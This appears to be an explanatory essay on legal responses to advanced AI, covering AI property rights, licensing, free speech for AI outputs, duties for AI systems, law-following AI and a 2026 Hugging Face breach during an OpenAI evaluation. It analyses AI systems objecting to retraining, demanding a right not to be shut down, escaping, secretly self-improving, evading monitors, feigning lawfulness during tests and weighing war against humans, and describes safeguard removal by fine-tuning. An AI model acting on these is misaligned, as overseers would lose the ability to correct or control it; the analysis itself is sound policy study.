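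This works because people do not need AI chips to live. But they do need energy. If energy is the scarce resource and the AI system can maintain a server with less of it than a person uses, the system would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve than to hire them. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but suggest that a powerful AI system might build fusion reactors and end the shortage. However, a system that learned to make chips cheaply might then run short of electricity.

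Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI system can do an hour of a cleaner's work with chip time worth 10 cents, it will pay the cleaner at most 10 cents for that hour. Filan raised the problem of wages too low to live on, and added that explaining a task to a person might take a very advanced system more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that either could happen and called for more research. He also said that both sides need to believe trade could continue indefinitely. Filan pointed out that this makes research on the question awkward, because a clear answer could lead to the war everyone wants to avoid. Salib still thought it was probably better to know, since people could use the early years of trade, and the legal influence over AI systems that comes with it, to make a good outcome more likely.

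Another argument for AI property rights depends less on human labor. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviewed Assadi, the chief of staff of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. Assadi argues that AI systems with property would come to rely on the property system and would not want to undermine it by robbing people. This would still give people some protection after their labor had lost its value, provided that AI systems could not agree to exclude people and keep the system for themselves.

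### Would reputation do instead?

Filan also asked Salib whether AI systems need legal rights, since much human business relies on reputation. A customer who pays for a flight and never gets it can warn others, which is often cheaper than suing. Salib agreed that reputation matters but said it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Large purchases from strangers are usually backed by law. Today an AI system might build a good reputation and a balance in cryptocurrency, but its owner could legally take it all.

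That answer is convincing when a company owns an AI system and keeps it on its own servers. It is weaker when the system has already escaped, because the owner cannot easily rob it and it might find people willing to trade with it illegally. Salib and Goldstein concede that law is not all-powerful, but they claim that it coordinates millions of people who would otherwise follow the existing rules, under which the owner decides.

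### The cost to developers

Salib told Filan that an AI system could not bargain meaningfully if its developer could direct all of its time or switch it off for making a deal with someone else. It would need something like a right not to be killed and the freedom to refuse work. He called the proposal radical from the companies' point of view. An A-corp would be much less radical, because its human owners would keep the profits.

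Filan suspected that the proposal amounted to a pause on AI development, since few companies would pay to train a system that could then leave. Salib thought a pause was one possible result, but that companies might instead build less independent systems or move to another country. Alternatively, an AI system could owe its developer perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned 100 times their money. The payments would discourage some trades, as a tax does, but unlike most taxes they would eventually end.

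Training raises a problem that neither of them solved. A system gains abilities gradually, and at some point it might qualify for rights and object to further training that could change its goals. The developer might then have to stop training it, even if it could still become much more capable. Salib said he had not thought much about this. Developers might respond by keeping each system just below the threshold for rights, but they would need to know where that threshold was.

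### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems reach moderate power. It may be impossible to tell when that is about to happen, so they would rather grant the rights too early than too late. They expect little danger from giving rights to weak systems, which people could still control. An early grant would also be a costly signal to AI systems that people meant to cooperate, because people would be giving up profits they could have taken by force.

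However, the law could give AI systems these rights too early. Most American states let children cancel their contracts, because children make bad bargains. Some current AI systems also make bad bargains. Salib and Goldstein cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They suggest that the best time to grant the rights might be as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit.

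The main argument against granting rights early is that it might be impossible to undo. They answer that after a failed AI takeover, or something equally frightening, people would unite against AI systems and the rights would not stop them. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for rights as a commitment. If people would withdraw the rights after a bad enough scare, an AI system has to worry that it could lose them because of another system's actions or a false alarm. The answer also depends on the warning being visible and coming in time.

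### Other rights, and objections to personhood

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems some rights that people value, namely the rights to improve themselves, to reproduce and to keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance of power or make it harder to judge. Reproduction is a particular problem because AI systems could copy themselves and very quickly outnumber humans. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but they note that foreign companies and immigrants can often rely on contract and property law without being able to vote.

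They have both been visiting scholars at Forethought, a research organization that interviewed them about the rights article in 2025 and later about a new paper. In the second interview, *Liberalism Forever*, they went further than the article, preferring to extend the vote to AI systems with their own values rather than hand all decisions to superintelligent AI. This is surprising given their earlier point about copying. The law would first have to decide what counts as a single AI system, since one that can make a million copies of itself could outvote a city.

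Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and a 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from recognizing an AI system as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Salib and Goldstein can easily answer the point about sentience, because corporations have private law rights and nobody thinks they are sentient. But laws like these would make it hard for an AI system to own property or sue in its own name. An A-corp might avoid this problem, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI system that runs it.

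The objection that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility is harder to answer. Salib told Filan that much of the liability for harm should fall on the AI system itself, since a developer that has to let its system go can no longer do much about its behavior. The developer could still be liable for negligent training, and a court could hold both responsible. But the neighbor of the chemical plant would again have to prove negligence by the company, or else collect from an AI system that might have no money. Salib suggested that the law could deny AI systems bankruptcy and make them pay over time out of future earnings. That would help only if the system kept earning and a court could still reach its money.

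## Regulation to prevent loss of control

Several legal scholars have proposed rules to keep people from losing control of AI systems. These rules aim to prevent harm, whereas compensation from a company or from an AI system's future earnings comes after it. Some of the rules would bind developers, others individual engineers, and others the AI systems themselves.

### Developers and their systems

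State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. The subjects ranged from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that laws about particular uses of AI cannot address dangers from the underlying system. They want "systemic" rules that cover AI as a technology, starting in research and development.

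The article begins with an experiment at MIT. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training a language model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. The researchers removed these safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the model then gave advice on recreating a pandemic virus. The article acknowledges that instructions are not the hardest part of such an attack. A law on AI in hospitals or banks would not have covered this model, which was dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy and alter them, and regulators cannot watch every later use.

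In another example, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward signal in a training run, so the model learned to produce whatever human raters disliked most. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The error involved no product and injured no customer, so a rule about products would not have applied. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an error as a major accident.

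Companies would need government approval before developing a new AI system and before putting one to a new use. Oversight would cover the system's design, objectives, training runs, tests and release. To get a license, a company might have to show that its system was safe and accurate and that the company had plans for a disaster. Companies might also have to spend significant sums on alignment research. Regulators could restrict or ban especially risky kinds of AI, such as systems that repeatedly improve themselves, rewrite their own source code, act with great autonomy or control many physical tools.

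Part of that list is out of date. The paper noted in 2024 that nobody had yet deployed such systems in their full form, but autonomous agents are now ordinary commercial products. A ban would have to set a limit on how much autonomy is allowed.

Regulators would also have to decide without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Arbel and his co-authors apply a precautionary rule called maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Under this rule, avoiding extinction can justify giving up enormous benefits. But maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome may be, and caution has its own worst outcome, such as a pandemic that more advanced AI could have stopped. The authors would relax the rules in such an emergency. They acknowledge that critics will say this might come too late, but reply that slightly better preparation for uncertain threats cannot justify having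 no regulation. That is a good reply to people who want no rules, but it does not show how strict the rules should be.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues the opposite, that law should not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves. One of its reasons is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Licensing is vulnerable to this, since large companies can afford long applications and may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out. But waiting is safe only if lawmakers can correct their mistakes later, which they might not be able to do after a loss of control.

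### Engineers

Sharma (2025) also wants to intervene before anyone builds a dangerous product, but doubts that government has the agility or expertise to do it alone. In the related article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine. Engineers would need standardized training and proof of competence before building commercial AI products. They would write technical and ethical standards for each field and police one another. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care could face a malpractice claim and lose the right to practice.

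Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months to help hospitals with COVID-19. Some went from design to use in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Under Sharma's proposal, selling such a tool could be malpractice. An engineer whose employer wanted to skip a test would also have a stronger reason to refuse, and any licensed engineer hired as a replacement would have to follow the same standard.

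The proposal is suited to preventing errors that competent engineers already know how to avoid. It is less useful against misalignment, because nobody has found a reliable way to prevent it that a profession could require. The profession could still forbid known bad practices, such as testing a dangerous system without isolating it. Licensing also gives less control when an AI system writes the code and the engineer only reviews it. And a profession that polices itself may protect its members, as a captured regulator protects an industry.

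### Are an AI system's outputs free speech?

American rules about what AI systems may produce could conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that effective safety laws have to include such rules, because nobody can confirm that a large model is safe by inspecting its weights, or guarantee its safety by choosing its training data. Regulators therefore need developers to test a model's outputs after training it, and to face legal consequences if those outputs are dangerous.

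The rules also need a margin for error. A model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent until a user finds a clever way to ask. Salib would let regulators act when a model gives instructions for something less deadly, such as tear gas or rat poison, because this suggests that users could also get instructions for something deadlier.

If these outputs were protected speech, courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. A ban on instructions for nerve agents might survive, but the wider ban, which would prevent more harm, might not. The test for speech that encourages crime, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), would be no easier to meet. It allows the government to punish such speech only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. AI developers usually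 intend the opposite, and safety regulators want to act long before any harm is imminent.

Salib argues that when an AI system produces output, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border officer in a totalitarian state, shaped the game to convey a message, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4 to discuss almost anything, including subjects its engineers probably knew nothing about, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. Users are not speaking through the model either, since they ask it questions to get something they did not already have. The AI system has no constitutional rights of its own, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

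Salib would give AI outputs some protection. People have an interest in hearing what an AI system produces and in using the system to write, but courts apply more lenient tests to laws that burden listening or the tools of speech.

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Lemley, Henderson and Volokh, 2023) leans toward protecting AI outputs, based partly on the rights of developers but more on the rights of users to listen and to speak. A reply to Salib in Lawfare compares developers, who select training data and fine-tune a model, to newspaper publishers, who set an editorial direction without writing every article. The free speech group FIRE warned in a 2025 *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* that without protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. A government could, for example, stop chatbots from criticizing it and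 call this a safety measure.

Both sides accept that listeners have rights, so the outcome depends largely on how strong those rights are when the speaker has none. Supreme Court precedent supports both sides. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), it let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak.

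Salib's argument about developers may also weaken as alignment improves. A company that can reliably train its model to defend particular values has a better claim to be speaking through it. Broad rules about outputs could then become harder to defend, though instructions for a nerve agent would still not be valuable speech.

The first court to consider whether the First Amendment protects AI output let the defendant, the chatbot company Character.AI, assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output but declined, at that early stage, to call the output protected speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case then settled, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), which argues that many outputs deserve protection.

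Some safety rules don't depend on the answer, because they limit what a company does rather than what its model may output. One example is a requirement to isolate a dangerous test from the internet.

### Duties for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would also regulate AI systems directly, which they think becomes possible once the systems have private law rights. A system with money and contracts has something to lose, so a court could fine it or ban it from certain business, much as a dishonest lawyer can be disbarred.

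The same rights could help a misaligned system gather power. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence until nobody could restrain it. In Salib and Goldstein's analysis, the rights would raise the overall risk only if three conditions all held:

1. The system has moderate power when it receives the rights.
2. It can use them to become meaningfully more powerful.
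3. It gains so much power that fighting people would cost it little and trading with them would bring it nothing.

They argue that a weaker system would remain controllable even if it had money, and that a much stronger one would be deadly with or without rights. The first claim is partly true by definition, because they don't count a system as weak if money alone would make it a serious threat. They also think the rights would reduce risk on balance, because in their model a moderately powerful system without rights would almost certainly fight. At worst, the rights would delay a war, although people might then face a stronger opponent. But if people had a good chance of containing the system peacefully, granting it rights could make a manageable problem fatal.

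If AIs gained more power, people could be worse off even without a war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from fighting and should prefer any peaceful deal that gives it more. By the same arithmetic, if the AI side raised its chance of winning to 95%, it would expect 76% from war and would have no reason to accept less in peace. People would expect only 4% from fighting, so they might agree to a very bad deal.

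To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. The law could also require the systems to tell regulators how they used their computing power, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights.

Ordinary damages would not deter a secret upgrade, which might harm nobody at the time. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much the breach helped the system gain uncontrollable power. Suppose an upgrade is worth $10 million to a system and regulators catch one such breach in ten. The fine must then exceed $100 million. If the upgrade also makes the system better at hiding, so that regulators catch only one breach in 100, the fine must exceed $1 billion, which may be more than the system owns. If the upgrade would put the system beyond the reach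 of any court, no fine is large enough. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the article.)

The duties would therefore work better against systems that expect to remain under the law than against those trying to escape it. A system that could copy itself to unknown computers might file honest reports about one copy while secretly improving another. Handing over its weights would help little if, as Salib wrote in the free speech article, nobody can interpret them. Regulators might have more success with the companies that sell chips and computing time, since a large upgrade would need both.

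Salib and Goldstein also suggest defenses that do not depend on the system's honesty, including an imperfect off switch and an emergency mechanism that could cripple advanced AI chip production. Either would give a hostile system more to lose by attacking, but also a reason to disable the defense first.

### Training AI systems to obey the law

Salib and Goldstein's penalties are meant for AI systems that would break the law if they benefited from it. Supporters of law-following AI would instead train systems to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. In August 2025, LawAI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to discuss the idea. Arbel, Salib and 30 others wrote the resulting report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which does not try to state a consensus.

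An AI agent that did whatever its user intended would help a criminal as readily as anyone else. Developers could give it moral principles, but people disagree about morality and nobody elected the developers to choose. Law is more legitimate and usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about it. The argument for making agents follow the law is strongest for agents that work for governments. Immunity and pardons already protect many officials from liability, and few workshop participants disputed that liability would deter AI agents even less.

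However, people often dislike perfect enforcement of even the laws they support, such as speed limits. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Many laws require "reasonable" conduct, which agents may not judge as legal theory expects. In a study that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, both jurors and language models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, the factors in the formula from the 1947 barge case. A law-following agent would also be a poor safeguard against a government that had rewritten the law to keep itself in power.

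Unlike penalties, training AI systems to obey the law could work even when nobody is watching. But developers who cannot reliably make a system do what they intend cannot be sure that it will obey the law either, and a misaligned system might behave lawfully only during tests. Penalties are meant for systems whose training has failed, but they still require someone to notice the breach.

### What the rules would have changed at Hugging Face

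The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the European Union's AI Office. OpenAI's report to the AI Office does not prove that European law required one. LawAI also cites assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

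OpenAI was the most obvious party to regulate. A rule about customers' uses would not have covered an internal test, but the oversight that Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose would have. A license could have required stronger isolation, which might have prevented the breach if regulators had known how much isolation was needed. Safety rules could also make such accidents more common, because regulators need tests of dangerous abilities. Salib's plan to regulate outputs depends on such tests too. Any law that required them would need to make them safe to run.

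The professional standard Sharma proposes could have given engineers grounds to refuse to run a poorly isolated test. But the license would have to cover internal experiments as well as commercial products. The First Amendment would have been little obstacle to either rule, because breaking into another company's computers is not protected speech, even when an agent does it by writing commands.

Fining the agents would have achieved nothing, since they owned nothing. Training them to follow the law might have helped, because the law on breaking into computers is fairly clear. But an agent in a hacking test has permission to attack only some computers, and it must identify which ones to stay within the law.

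### Three federal bills

Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the online publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. CLAIR has no documented role in any of the proposals.

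Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not by itself have specified how OpenAI should isolate a test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is closer to the licensing Arbel and his co-authors want, but they would also require approval before development. Approval at release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing.

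The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal best suited to the Hugging Face breach. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a badly isolated test before it began. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could have given Hugging Face a claim for its losses. How much liability would deter developers depends partly on their insurers, and some participants at the Cambridge workshop pointed out that insurance does not seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, two years after the breach.
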